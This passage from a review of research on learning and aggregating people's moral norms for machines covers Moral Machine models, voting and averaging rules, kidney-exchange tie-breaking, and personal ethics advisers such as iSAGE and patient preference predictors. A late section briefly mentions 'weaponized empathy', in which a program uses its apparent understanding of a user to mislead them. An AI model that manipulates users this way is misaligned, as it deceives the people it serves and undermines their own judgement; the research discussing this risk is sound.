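Quota sampling addresses the mismatch earlier, by recruiting a set number of people from each group. Unlike reweighting, it can reach people who would never visit a website about car crashes. It still misses people who refuse all surveys, and a balanced sample can become unbalanced as people drop out. To prevent that, researchers should count only people who finish the survey toward each quota. They can also set quotas for patients or doctors, but someone must first decide that those are the right people to ask.

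Fitting a separate model to each group keeps a large group's answers from outweighing a small group's, but it doesn't make the respondents more typical of their group. A country's model fitted to 101 young graduates still describes only young graduates. How people are grouped also matters. The Moral Machine assigned people to countries by their internet address, so a Saudi student in Toronto counted as Canadian. A sensible check is whether a group's model predicts new answers from its members better than a model fitted to everyone does.

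Separate models are more useful against the complaint that a model captures the wrong population's norms. A researcher could fit one model to patients, one to doctors and one to the public, and see where their predictions differ. If all three predict the same recipient for the kidney, nobody needs to settle whose norms should count in that case. The cases where they differ show how much the choice of population matters.

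The Etzionis' proposal avoids sampling by having each person's bot learn only from that person. If the bot has enough evidence about Maria, it doesn't matter how many other women answered a survey. But someone who pays in cash and shares a phone with the family would leave the bot little evidence. If the bot filled the gaps with a group average or a language model's guess, the sampling problem would return.

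The proposal does less for people other than the owner. If a car follows its owner's norms, the norms of a cyclist beside it don't affect how it drives, and only the law protects the cyclist. A toddler on the pavement has no ethics bot, and none of the other remedies includes the toddler's views. Researchers can ask parents how a car should behave around small children, but the answers would describe the parents' norms.

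Some machines have no single owner whose norms they can follow. A hospital that uses a machine to allocate kidneys can't adopt one person's norms just because she is on the committee, so it has to decide whom to ask.

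## Combining many people's norms into one rule

The hospital will have hundreds of people's norms about who should get a kidney, but a shared system of this kind needs one rule to treat like cases alike. If the hospital used a different person's model each day, two similar patients might get different answers because they arrived on different days.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to combine many people's norms into one rule. Researchers can pool everyone's answers and fit a single model to them. They can also fit a model to each person, then either have the models vote on each case or merge them into one model.

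### From answers to a decision in four steps

Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that merges people's models and then votes. It is for driverless cars that can't avoid a crash, and it has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons. The researchers used 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people made on the Moral Machine website, about 14 each.
2. Model each voter by fitting a set of weights to that person's choices.
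3. Summarise by averaging the weights, so that one set stands for everybody.
4. Vote. When a crash is about to happen, use the averaged weights to estimate how the population would rank the options, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

The system summarizes the 1.3 million models because a car has only a fraction of a second to decide, which is not enough time to run them all.

The fourth step seems to require a choice of voting rule, and voting rules can disagree. Suppose 100 people rank three options:

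| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

A wins if the rule is to pick the option with the most first places. B wins under the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second. B gets 125 points, C gets 95 and A gets 80.

Noothigattu and his co-authors proved that this problem disappears under their model, because all common voting rules choose the option with the highest average score as the winner or a joint winner. The theorem covers any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never harms an option when somebody ranks it higher. It holds because the model gives each option an average score and adds random variation of the same size to all of them. If A has a higher average than B, any ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped.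 A therefore does at least as well as B under any of these rules, so the car only has to calculate each option's average score and pick the highest.

However, the theorem applies to the summary, not to the people whose views it summarizes. No model of this kind could produce the 100 rankings in the table, because it would replace the factions with one set of average scores and some random variation. The averaging determines how much each side's views count before the system holds a vote.

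The researchers tested the steps separately. In simulations with 20 voters and five options, weights learned from 30 comparisons per voter produced the same winner as the voters' true weights 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4%. To test the summary on the Moral Machine data, they compared its choices with those of a slower method, a Borda count of rankings drawn from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten, so averaging changed few decisions. But nobody knows how the 1.3 million visitors would have voted, and 14 answers are few for learning one person's weights.

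Some of the same researchers later worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that passes on donated food. The voters there were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many of them answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models of these voters predicted about 90% of their choices.

### What averaging does to a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) objects that averaging people's weights gives a minority less than its share. The argument treats each person's weights as an arrow. Suppose a rule for allocating kidneys uses two features, a patient's youth and time spent waiting. The weight on youth is how far the arrow extends to the right, and the weight on waiting is how far it extends up. Only the arrow's direction affects the rule's decisions, because doubling both weights leaves every patient's rank the same.

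Suppose 70% of people care only about youth and 30% care only about waiting time. Everybody answers honestly, and all the arrows have length 1. The two groups' arrows are at 90 degrees to each other, and the average is

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3)

The averaged rule's arrow is 23.2 degrees from the majority's. If the differences between patients are equally likely to point in any direction, the share of pairs for which two arrows give different answers is the angle between them divided by 180. The two groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart, so the groups disagree about half of all pairs. The averaged rule departs from the majority's view in 23.2/180, or 12.9%, of all pairs, and in those it matches the minority's view. The minority therefore gets its way in 23.2/90, or 25.8%, of the disputed pairs.

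Now suppose the minority mainly favours older patients and also gives some credit for waiting, so that its arrow is at 150 degrees to the majority's. The average is

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−0.87, 0.5) = (0.44, 0.15)

This is only 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins 18.8/150 = 12.5% of disputes. The same calculation for other angles gives:

| Angle between the groups | Average's angle from the majority | Disputes the 30% minority wins |
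|---|---|---|
| 60° | 17.0° | 28.3% |
| 90° | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 120° | 25.3° | 21.1% |
| 150° | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 0° | 0% |

The more the minority disagrees with the majority, the smaller its share. When the two groups want opposite things, the minority's weights cancel part of the majority's, so the average arrow is shorter but points the same way as the majority's.

Averaging still treats the minority better than having these people vote on each pair of patients, because the majority would win every vote. Feffer and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which a group that makes up 30% of the people should win 30% of the disputes. That standard makes little sense for a single decision, which somebody has to lose, but it is much more attractive for a rule that a hospital will apply thousands of times, because otherwise the same people would lose nearly every time.

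The assumption of equal lengths also affects the result. Tom's weights are exactly twice Maria's, which means he applies the same values more consistently. A plain average counts him twice as much as her, and Noothigattu's team averaged the weights without rescaling them. Researchers can first rescale everyone's weights to the same length, but then someone who answered almost at random has as much influence as someone with a firm view.

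### When groups misreport

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Suppose the 70% who care only about youth expect the minority to report that only waiting matters. The majority can pretend to hold waiting against a patient and report weights of 0.90 for youth and −0.43 for waiting. The average is then

0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0)

Waiting time no longer affects the result, and the majority wins every dispute. The minority already reports the most extreme view it can, so it can't do better by changing its report.

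Feffer and his co-authors prove that the larger group can always do this, whatever the smaller one reports. Whenever the two groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its report, the majority gets its way. For a 30% minority, such a point exists as long as the groups' true arrows are less than about 155 degrees apart. At wider angles, at least one group can always gain by changing its report.

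The proof assumes that people submit their weights directly and know the size and views of the other group. Someone who judged 13 crashes on a website knew none of this and had nothing to gain. Patient associations that advise a hospital might have both the knowledge and the motive, and many researchers recommend this kind of participation.

### Alternatives to the average

A median is harder to manipulate. The hospital could sort everybody's weights for each feature and take the middle one, which doesn't move when someone at the extreme reports an even more extreme value. But if 70% of people share the same weights, the median always matches theirs, so the minority wins no disputes even when everyone is honest.

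Another option is to pick a voter at random and use that person's norms. A 30% minority then gets its way in 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying, since a person's answers matter only if that person is picked. Economists have known about this method since the 1970s, but most have disliked it because it leaves so much to chance. If the hospital draws once, a single and possibly eccentric person decides about every patient, but if it draws again for each kidney, it may treat similar patients differently.

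Baharav and colleagues found a fixed rule that avoids both problems. Their "angular mean" is the arrow that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (group's share) × (angle between the rule and the group's arrow)²

With two groups at 90 degrees, this means minimising 0.7*x*² + 0.3(90 − *x*)², where *x* is the rule's angle from the majority's arrow. The minimum is at *x* = 27, which is 30% of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's. At 150 degrees the minimum is at 45, again 30% of the way, so the minority wins 30% of disputes in both cases.

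Baharav and her co-authors prove that, with any number of groups, each group will in the long run agree with the rule on a share of pairs at least as large as the group's share of the people. Like Feffer's team, they assume that differences between patients are equally likely to point in any direction. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it counts pairs on which everybody agrees. By this standard, even the ordinary average is fair to the minority when the groups are 90 degrees apart, since it agrees with the minority on 63% of pairs. At 150 degrees it agrees with them on 27%, just below the required 30%.

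The angular mean doesn't prevent misreporting. In the 90-degree example, the majority could get exactly the result it wants by reporting an arrow about 39 degrees from its true one, on the side away from the minority.

| Method | Minority wins at 90° | Minority wins at 150° | Can the majority gain by misreporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on each pair | 0% | 0% | No, it already wins everything |
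| Median of each weight | 0% | 0% | No, it already wins everything |
| Average of weights | 25.8% | 12.5% | Yes |
| Angular mean | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Randomly chosen voter | 30% on average | 30% on average | No |

The choice of method hardly matters on existing survey data, because the voters are so alike. Baharav and her colleagues compared five methods on three sets of weights, which came from the Moral Machine, from 404 people who judged kidney patients, and from 19 people involved in distributing food. All five methods were about equally fair, and the ordinary average was never more than 1.2 degrees from the angular mean. In the Moral Machine data, two voters' arrows were typically only 21 degrees apart. This similarity also helps explain why Noothigattu's summary agreed so well with the slower vote.

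The methods separated when the researchers kept only the two features that divided voters most. They scored each method by how often its rankings agreed with the worst-treated voter, as a multiple of that voter's fair share:

| Data, two features only | Average of weights | Angular mean | Borda count | Borda with falling influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 76 |
| Moral Machine | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 30 |
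| Food donations | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |

A score below 1 means that someone got less than their share. The method in the last column ranks one batch of patients at a time and reduces voters' influence as they get their way. It is by far the fairest to individual voters, but it has no fixed weights, so a hospital using it would have to tell some patients that they ranked lower because of who else was in the batch.

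Feffer and his co-authors doubt that any formula can reconcile people whose values really conflict, and they recommend discussion alongside voting. In the kidney example, discussion might reveal that the two groups disagree about a fact that a doctor could settle, such as how much harm a long wait does. But a million people can't hold a discussion, and a smaller meeting may pressure a minority into giving in without persuading it. Something similar happened to some participants in the experiment with Reddit dilemmas when they saw bare percentages.

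### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) took the simplest approach and pooled everybody's answers. A kidney exchange is for patients who have a willing donor whose kidney they can't use. If Ann's husband can give to Ben and Ben's sister can give to Ann, both patients get a kidney. Several countries use algorithms to find the set of swaps that treats the most patients. Often more than one set treats that many, and the algorithm has to choose between them. Freedman and colleagues used people's moral judgements only to break these ties.

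They first asked 100 people which facts about a patient a hospital ought to consider. The most common answers were age (80 people), health that depends on behaviour, such as drinking (53), and other health problems (44). The question had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its total. Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairings of the eight patient types that these three features make possible. From the 8,092 answers, the researchers estimated one Bradley-Terry score *p* for each type, so that

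*P*(A chosen over B) = *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B))

They later repeated the simulation with evenly spaced scores that kept the types in the same order:

| Patient type | Fitted score | Evenly spaced score |
|---|---|---|
| Age 30, drinks rarely, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Age 30, drinks rarely, had cancer | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| Age 30, drinks often, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| Age 70, drinks rarely, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
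| Age 30, drinks often, had cancer | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| Age 70, drinks rarely, had cancer | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| Age 70, drinks often, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| Age 70, drinks often, had cancer | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The adapted algorithm finds the plans that allow the most transplants, then picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. In 20 simulations of five years each, about 61.7% of patients got a match whether or not the algorithm used the scores. With the scores, it matched the highest-scoring type of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type, whereas it matched all types at about the same rate without them. Nearly all of this change was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those with a type O patient, because other pairs usually found a match anyway.

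Under this formula, a patient whom people prefer to another with probability 0.9 gets nine times the other's score. Noothigattu and his co-authors warned that such a score doesn't mean the patient has nine times the value. Treating the scores as values can change a decision. Suppose one plan saves a patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, while another saves two of the second type. The first plan has the higher total under the fitted scores, 1.003 to 0.472, but the second has the higher total under the evenly spaced scores, 1.998 to 1.993.

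Freedman's team had the same doubt, so they tried the evenly spaced scores, and almost nothing changed in the simulation. The objection is correct but made little practical difference here, because the results depended almost entirely on the order of the types. It would matter a great deal if a hospital used the scores to decide whether one young patient should come before two old ones. The researchers refused to use them that way because they had never asked anyone to compare different numbers of patients.

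### What pooling hides

A single set of scores also hides disagreement. Most participants put the young, healthy patient who rarely drank first, but some didn't, and the tie-breaker never uses their ranking. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) uses the same answers to estimate how weights vary from person to person. Each time a patient and donor join the exchange, the program draws a set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. This is similar to picking a participant at random and using their weights, though the weights drawn needn't belong to any real person.

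Freedman measured success by the rank of the recipient's type under the drawn weights, from 1 (best) to 8. The median rank was 3.24 with the new method, 3.66 with the pooled scores and 4.06 with no scores. The test favours the new method, because Freedman judged each match by the same weights that the program used to choose it. The more informative finding is that less popular patients got more matches than under the pooled scores, and the total number of transplants didn't fall.

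Pooling can also go wrong when the model builds scores from features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that a Bradley-Terry model fitted this way can break basic principles of voting. One of these, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, is that if every voter prefers one option to another, the preferred option should rank higher. A pooled model can get this wrong when two options have almost identical features, because reversing them barely reduces its accuracy and the weights that reverse them may fit the other answers better. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that makes fewer such errors.

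The fault doesn't arise when every type has its own score, as in Freedman's tie-breaker. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry ranking is then equivalent to a Borda count. Averaging people's weights also avoids the fault, because if every person's weights give A a higher score than B, the averaged weights do too. So averaging, which Feffer's team criticised, is safer than pooling in one respect, provided that each person's weights are accurate.

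### Ruling options out

All these methods are designed to find the best option. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask instead which options a society should refuse to accept. Each voter ranks the options and marks which ones are acceptable. The researchers give three reasons for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

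One way to protect minorities is to give each group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if none of its members accepts it and they all rank it low enough. If the group makes up 30% of the voters, every member must prefer more than 70% of the options to the one they want to block. With 100 options, such a group could block up to 29, whatever everyone else wants. The veto has no effect when the objectors have little in common, because they must all rank the same option near the bottom.

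Dong and colleagues tested this on 319 sets of four AI-written answers to ethical questions, which people had ranked and could mark as unacceptable. In 50 of the sets, accepting any answer that at least half of the people approved let through one that a minority should have been able to block. The veto alone let through an answer that fewer than half approved in 52 sets. A combined rule avoided both faults. It limits the share of options a group can block to the ratio of objectors to approvers, so if 30% object and 70% approve, the 30% can block up to about 43% of the options. It also requires every accepted answer to have the approval of at least half.

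The researchers got similar results with kidney patients, but they had to infer which patients each person found acceptable from that person's scoring weights, counting any patient with a positive score as approved. Nobody had said that giving a kidney to the other patients would be unacceptable. The method also assumes that voters are honest, and a group could widen its veto by marking options it finds tolerable as unacceptable.

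A veto is better suited to limiting what a machine may do than to deciding among the permitted options. A hospital could use a veto to exclude policies that some patients find intolerable, but it would need another method to choose among the rest. The combined rule may also reject every option, which would leave a car with failed brakes, for example, without an instruction.

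## Showing people their own norms

A description of Maria's norms can also be shown to Maria. It doesn't have to be combined with descriptions of other people's norms, but she has to be able to understand it and judge whether it is true of her.

The Etzionis suggested that people use ethics bots to assess themselves. Adolescents, people in psychotherapy and many others wonder whether they are good people and do enough for others. Studies suggest that people often rate themselves far too high or too low. A bot could give them a more candid assessment, show how they compare with others in their community, and track whether they improve. A man who learned that he had given less to charity than he thought could then set his financial app to give more.

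As with the golfer's Sundays, the bot corrects a mistaken belief about a fact and doesn't reveal a norm. The man must already have thought he ought to give more, or the figure wouldn't have bothered him. Comparing him with his neighbours is riskier, because if he learns that he gives twice as much as they do, he may decide to give less, much as visitors to the littered car park dropped more handbills.

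### Working from stated values

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017), Giubilini and Savulescu proposed software that starts from values the user gives it. Someone who wants to protect the environment may throw a cup into the wrong bin because they don't know what the cup is made of or what happens to the rubbish. The advisor would look up such facts and rank the options by how well they fit the user's values. Its advice about what the user ought to do would always be conditional on those values.

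Few people could state a moral theory, so the software could also present cases to the user and infer rules from the answers. But the user would still mostly learn about the world, such as which restaurant buys meat from farms that treat animals well. That would help people who know what they value but lack time or information. It would help less with people who are wrong about their own behavior, such as the golfer who sincerely believes that he hardly ever misses church.

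O'Neill and colleagues describe another use for such software, which they call the "moral psychologist" function. The program would look for patterns in a person's judgements, identify the principles behind them, and point out where those principles conflict with one another or with what the person does. The person could then consider whether to endorse the principles.

### iSAGE

*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a program of this kind, called iSAGE (individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics). It relies on the view of some philosophers that we learn our values at least partly by inferring them from our choices, feelings and imaginings, although people often suppose that they know them by looking inward. A man who feels relieved when a charity cancels his volunteering shift has learned something about how much he wants to volunteer.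 His friends can see some of this evidence too, and they sometimes notice a pattern he has missed.

Giubilini and colleagues need to claim only that inference works, and they don't deny that introspection works too. They also think that people's choices shape their values as well as express them, so a program has to keep up as those values change.

iSAGE would work in three stages:

1. The user chooses the data. These could include written reflections, social media posts, answers to ethical questionnaires, transcripts of conversations about dilemmas, and records of behaviour.
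2. Developers take an existing language model and train it further on these data, so that it keeps its general command of language but its output reflects this person.
3. The user asks for advice. The reply describes what someone who had made the user's past choices seems to put first, and what such a person would probably do now. It also gives the program's degree of confidence and the evidence it relied on.

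The user can reject the reply. Giubilini and colleagues think that even this would help, because the user would have to consider why the description was wrong.

In a hypothetical example, Alex cares deeply about family and loyalty, phones her parents every week and visits every holiday. Then she takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that she is visiting less often, and suggests video calls. It also reports that family and loyalty have become less important to her relative to career and success over the past year.

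These two findings are hard to reconcile, because the missed visits are a failing only if Alex still puts her family first. The program can't determine that from her calendar, so it would be more useful if it showed her the dates of her visits and asked what had changed.

Giubilini and colleagues call their contribution theoretical, and when they wrote, nobody had tested a language model as a source of moral self-knowledge. Later evidence on whether language models can capture what is distinctive about a person is discouraging. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examines "digital twins", language models set up to answer as particular people would. In behavioural experiments, the twins reproduced the average effect across people but gave little information about which people differed from it. Newer models and richer information about each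 person improved some results, but not reliably enough to reduce the number of real people a study needs. Such a model's description of Alex might mostly describe people in general.

### The anchoring problem

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, asks what a personal adviser should do when its user disowns the portrait. He imagines an adviser that keeps two models, one of the user as she is and one of the person she wants to be, and gives advice meant to bring her closer to the second. A lapsed vegetarian who hopes to give up meat again is staying with a generous host, who offers her a meat dish. The adviser reminds her of her hope, and she replies that this isn't who she wants to be. There are three possible explanations:

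| Explanation | What she might say | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The models were wrong about her | She never held this value | Correct the models |
| Her values have changed | She no longer holds it | Update the models |
| She still holds the value, but she is making an excuse or doesn't know herself well | Either of these | Keep the models and question her denial |

Lang's "anchoring problem" is the difficulty of choosing between holding a person to her original values ("dropping anchor") and accepting whatever she says now ("chasing the horizon"). An adviser that always does the first will miss real changes of mind, while one that does the second will help her make excuses.

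His answer is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user each have to give reasons. If the user says her values have changed, the adviser asks why, and it asks for more justification when the change is large, sudden and hard to explain. She has to prove only that she really holds her new values, not that they are right. The adviser likewise has to give reasons for its doubts. It can't overrule her decision, but it can decline to revise its models until she gives a reason.

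By default, the adviser supports the view the user has endorsed on reflection. Lang doesn't make this a fixed rule, because of people like Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong. An adviser that held Huck to his stated principles would have urged him to turn Jim in.

Lang tries the method on a man who has told his adviser that he is a utilitarian, someone who thinks the right act is whichever does the most good overall. The adviser recommends giving his spare money to charity, and he objects that utilitarianism is too demanding. The adviser then asks whether he used to believe in utilitarianism, how he felt about the recommendation, what exactly he finds too demanding, and whether he has ever met a demand that at first seemed too great. His answers might show that he now holds a milder view, on which people must prevent serious harm when they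 can do so with little sacrifice, or that he was never a utilitarian. Or he may still think he ought to give and be looking for an excuse not to.

These questions would help someone who is honestly confused. They work less well on someone who is good at making excuses, since a man who only wants to keep his money can give the same reasons as one who has changed his mind. Lang admits that in the hardest cases the two may sound almost identical. Asking for reasons also favours people who argue well over people who have changed their minds but can't explain why.

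To get evidence from outside the argument, the adviser could ask whether a stranger with the same income should donate, or return to the subject a month later, when no donation is due. If the man thinks the stranger should donate, he is probably excusing himself. If the evidence is still unclear, Lang would have the adviser leave its models unchanged. The adviser could also show the man both descriptions, since nobody has to choose between them until he next asks for advice.

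### Patients who can't speak for themselves

Co-reasoning is impossible when the person can't take part. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped and whose brain was badly damaged. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive.

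In such cases, doctors often ask relatives to choose as the patient would have chosen. Relatives predict this only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best, and many find the responsibility very distressing. Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014, an idea that *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces to 2007. The predictor would use a public survey about hypothetical illnesses to estimate what a patient would want, based on the answers of people of similar age, sex and background.

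Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own reasons. Even if most young women like S would refuse tube feeding, S might have wanted it. In response, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, the P4. This would be a language model trained further on material such as S's emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and choices between hypothetical treatments, and perhaps on what her relatives say about her. It would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how strongly she would feel about each.

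The closest thing to a test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, another on information likely to be in medical records, and a third on richer personal information. All three were better than the participants' partners at predicting whether a participant would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The highest accuracy was 70.6%.

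The result is promising, but it concerned one question, and the participants could still answer for themselves. Even the demographic model beat the partners, so beating them doesn't show that personal information helps. The study also didn't test a language model trained on someone's writing. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the P4's proposers were still working on a detailed prototype and had not formally tested one.

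Testing it on patients like S is especially hard because nobody can ask them whether the prediction was right. Even people who recover may have changed their minds because of the illness. Researchers can ask healthy people about hypothetical cases, as the Swiss study did, but their answers may change. According to research cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Suppose a program correctly predicts 70% of people's present answers to a yes-or-no question, and 30% of people later switch sides, whether or not the program was right about them. Its predictions would match their later wishes in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Relatives who rely on an old conversation with the patient face the same difficulty.

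Critics also object that people present a polished version of themselves on social media. The P4's proposers reply that people can do this in formal advance planning too, and that the program could use other sources. Another worry is that the P4 would reproduce the views most common in the language model's original training data. The proposers think better training could prevent this, but the study of digital twins suggests that the worry is serious. If the P4 couldn't distinguish S's preferences from the average patient's, it would lose its advantage over the earlier predictor.

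*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that the program is unnecessary if S's messages show what she wanted, since her family and doctors can read them for themselves, and unhelpful if they don't, since it then has no evidence to use. This argument overlooks how much people write. A program might find one relevant email among 40,000, such as a message to a friend about a relative's stroke, and the family could then judge what it shows. But this supports a good search tool that returns S's own words more than it supports a program that predicts her decision from hints scattered through her messages.

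Two of the commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggest an approach that avoids much of the trouble. The P4 could draft an advance directive while the person is still well, and she could correct and approve it. Her family would then have a document she had read, and reviewing it would have given her a chance to find out what she thought.

### What happens when people see the portrait

Few experiments have shown people a model of their own values. The closest is *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), in which 20 people texted a chatbot for a month and were then each interviewed for two hours. Participants saw a map of the subjects they had talked about, with the supporting messages. They also judged the program's attempts to answer as they would and read its explanations of what it had inferred about their values. The researchers compared the program's estimates with the results of a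 standard 57-question survey of 19 values.

The estimates agreed moderately with people's own answers. They were too high for self-direction, which concerns thinking and acting independently, and too low for tradition. Participants liked having a "third-person mirror" and discovered new connections. They objected when the program gave too much weight to a passing remark, missed a cultural nuance or treated them as a type. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

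Like the approval ratings in the interviews about abortion, that figure doesn't show that the portraits were accurate. Many of the values in the survey, such as achievement, aren't moral norms.

People can also spot errors that a program cannot detect. In *Value Faces* (2026), participants examined profiles of the values they had expressed in chats with different people. One said he cared far more about achievement than his messages suggested. Another pointed out that she had her important conversations by phone or in person. A third found that apparently threatening and religious language came from silly photographs and a joke about the film *The Exorcist*.

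*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that draws conclusions about people from what they do on their computers. Its designers hadn't intended it for self-reflection, but many participants studied its conclusions closely. Some felt judged, and others found the exercise useful.

A similar system shows doctors the norms of their colleagues. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, gave 36 intensive-care doctors in Amsterdam 25 imaginary patients each and asked whether to continue life support, continue it for a trial week or withdraw it. A doctor can now enter the details of a case into a statistical model fitted to these answers and see what percentage of colleagues would choose each option. Colours show which way each detail pushes the decision.

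The model made some of the group's standards explicit. Age and the patient's or family's values mattered a great deal, while the expected length of stay seemed not to matter. Doctors in specialist training gave more weight to frailty than their seniors did. The group could now discuss whether it wants these standards. As in the experiment with Reddit dilemmas, the percentages might sway a doctor who disagrees, so it would be safer to show them only after the doctor has recorded a decision.

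These studies all show either how people react to a portrait or what a model can reveal. They provide little evidence that people come to know their norms better, and even less evidence that people follow them more often.

### Privacy

A program that describes someone's norms needs intimate data, and its conclusions may be more sensitive than the data. O'Neill and colleagues imagine a landlord who wants to know whether a tenant respects property, or someone who wonders whether their fiancée secretly thinks occasional cheating is acceptable. Employers, divorce lawyers and governments might want the results too. People tend to be less tolerant of moral disagreement than of other kinds, so someone whose results leaked could lose a friendship or a job.

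The Etzionis replied that nobody would have to use a bot, that users could encrypt their profiles, and that the law could protect a profile as it protects medical records. They also noted that data brokers already held up to 1,500 items of information about a person. But an ethics bot, unlike a list of purchases, might record that its user thinks adultery is acceptable, and that record might be wrong.

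Running the program on the user's own device, as proposed for iSAGE and the P4, would keep the data from the company that made the program. A jealous partner who knows the password could still read it. Running the program locally also doesn't settle whether users may give it emails that other people wrote in confidence. Those people could be exposed even if they never use such a program, and patterns found among users could help others guess the views of people who don't use one.

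### Deference and influence

People often trust machines too much, and Lang fears they may trust them even about their own values. A user who thinks an AI adviser has seen more of her life than she can remember may accept a false description of herself. The danger is greatest for people who consult the adviser constantly and have few friends to contradict it.

Even good advice can do harm if people follow it without understanding the reasons for it. In an example from O'Neill and colleagues, Flora's grandmother has lovingly cooked her a meat dish, and an AI adviser recommends eating it. If Flora eats it only because of the recommendation, she hasn't recognised that she owes her grandmother some appreciation, and she will be no better prepared for a similar choice. She also can't easily tell whether the advice reflects her values or those of the company that designed the program.

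iSAGE is supposed to reduce this risk by giving its reasons. Reasons help if the user checks them, but Yun and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on a program's explanations. They also warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a program uses its apparent understanding of someone to mislead them. Lang suggests that advisers should by default stick to plain text and factual statements, and avoid emotional appeals unless the user asks for them.

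A portrait of someone's norms can also change the person it describes. Giubilini and colleagues mention an environmentalist who learns that she has fallen short of her standards and gives up on the cause. If we learn our values partly by inferring them from evidence about ourselves, a portrait adds to that evidence, and a false one could lead us to adopt the values it describes. For example, an ethics bot that wrongly told a man he cared little about charity might make him care less.

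Some evidence suggests that language models can shift people's values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that conversations with them temporarily moved people's priorities towards personal concerns. One explanation it considers is that people repeat the model's wording in their own writing, then infer their attitudes partly from what they wrote. The study didn't concern portraits of people's norms. Although the shift was temporary, someone who consults an AI adviser every day might not have time to shift back.

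Lang replies that an adviser with no influence would be useless, and that friends, advertisers and politicians already influence us, often without our consent. This reply is fair when the adviser gives someone a reason they can examine, but weaker when the person changes only because the portrait described them a certain way. If people kept a dated statement of their values, written in their own words before they saw any portrait, they could at least see what had changed and ask themselves why.

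## From what people hold to what a machine should do

Suppose a hospital's sample matches the public, its models predict people's settled judgements, and its method of combining those judgements is fair to minorities. The hospital then knows that most people judge it wrong to give a kidney to someone who still drinks heavily while a similar patient who doesn't drink is waiting. That doesn't mean the hospital's software should pass over heavy drinkers.

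### The missing premise

The argument the hospital would need looks like this:

1. Most people judge that X is wrong.
2. Therefore, machines should not do X.

Someone can accept a report of what people think and reject an instruction based on it without contradiction. David Hume made the general point in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, where he complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step.

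Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, use the philosopher Daniel Singer's modern version of the is-ought gap, according to which no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a "relevantly normative" conclusion. The word "relevantly" excludes conclusions that contain a moral word but guide nobody, such as "either grass is green or lying is wrong", which follows logically from "grass is green". On this account, every survey result is a descriptive claim, even one that contains a moral word, such as "many people find deception unethical".

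Kim and his co-authors equate this gap, which for Hume is a missing step in an argument, with the "naturalistic fallacy". But G. E. Moore, who named that fallacy in 1903, meant a mistake about the meaning of a word: defining "good" as some natural property, such as being pleasant. The hospital would make Moore's mistake if it defined "wrong" as "judged wrong by most people", which would remove the need for a further step. But a person can know what most people think and still sensibly ask whether they are right. If the definition were correct, the first person to condemn slavery in a society that accepted it would have been contradicting herself.

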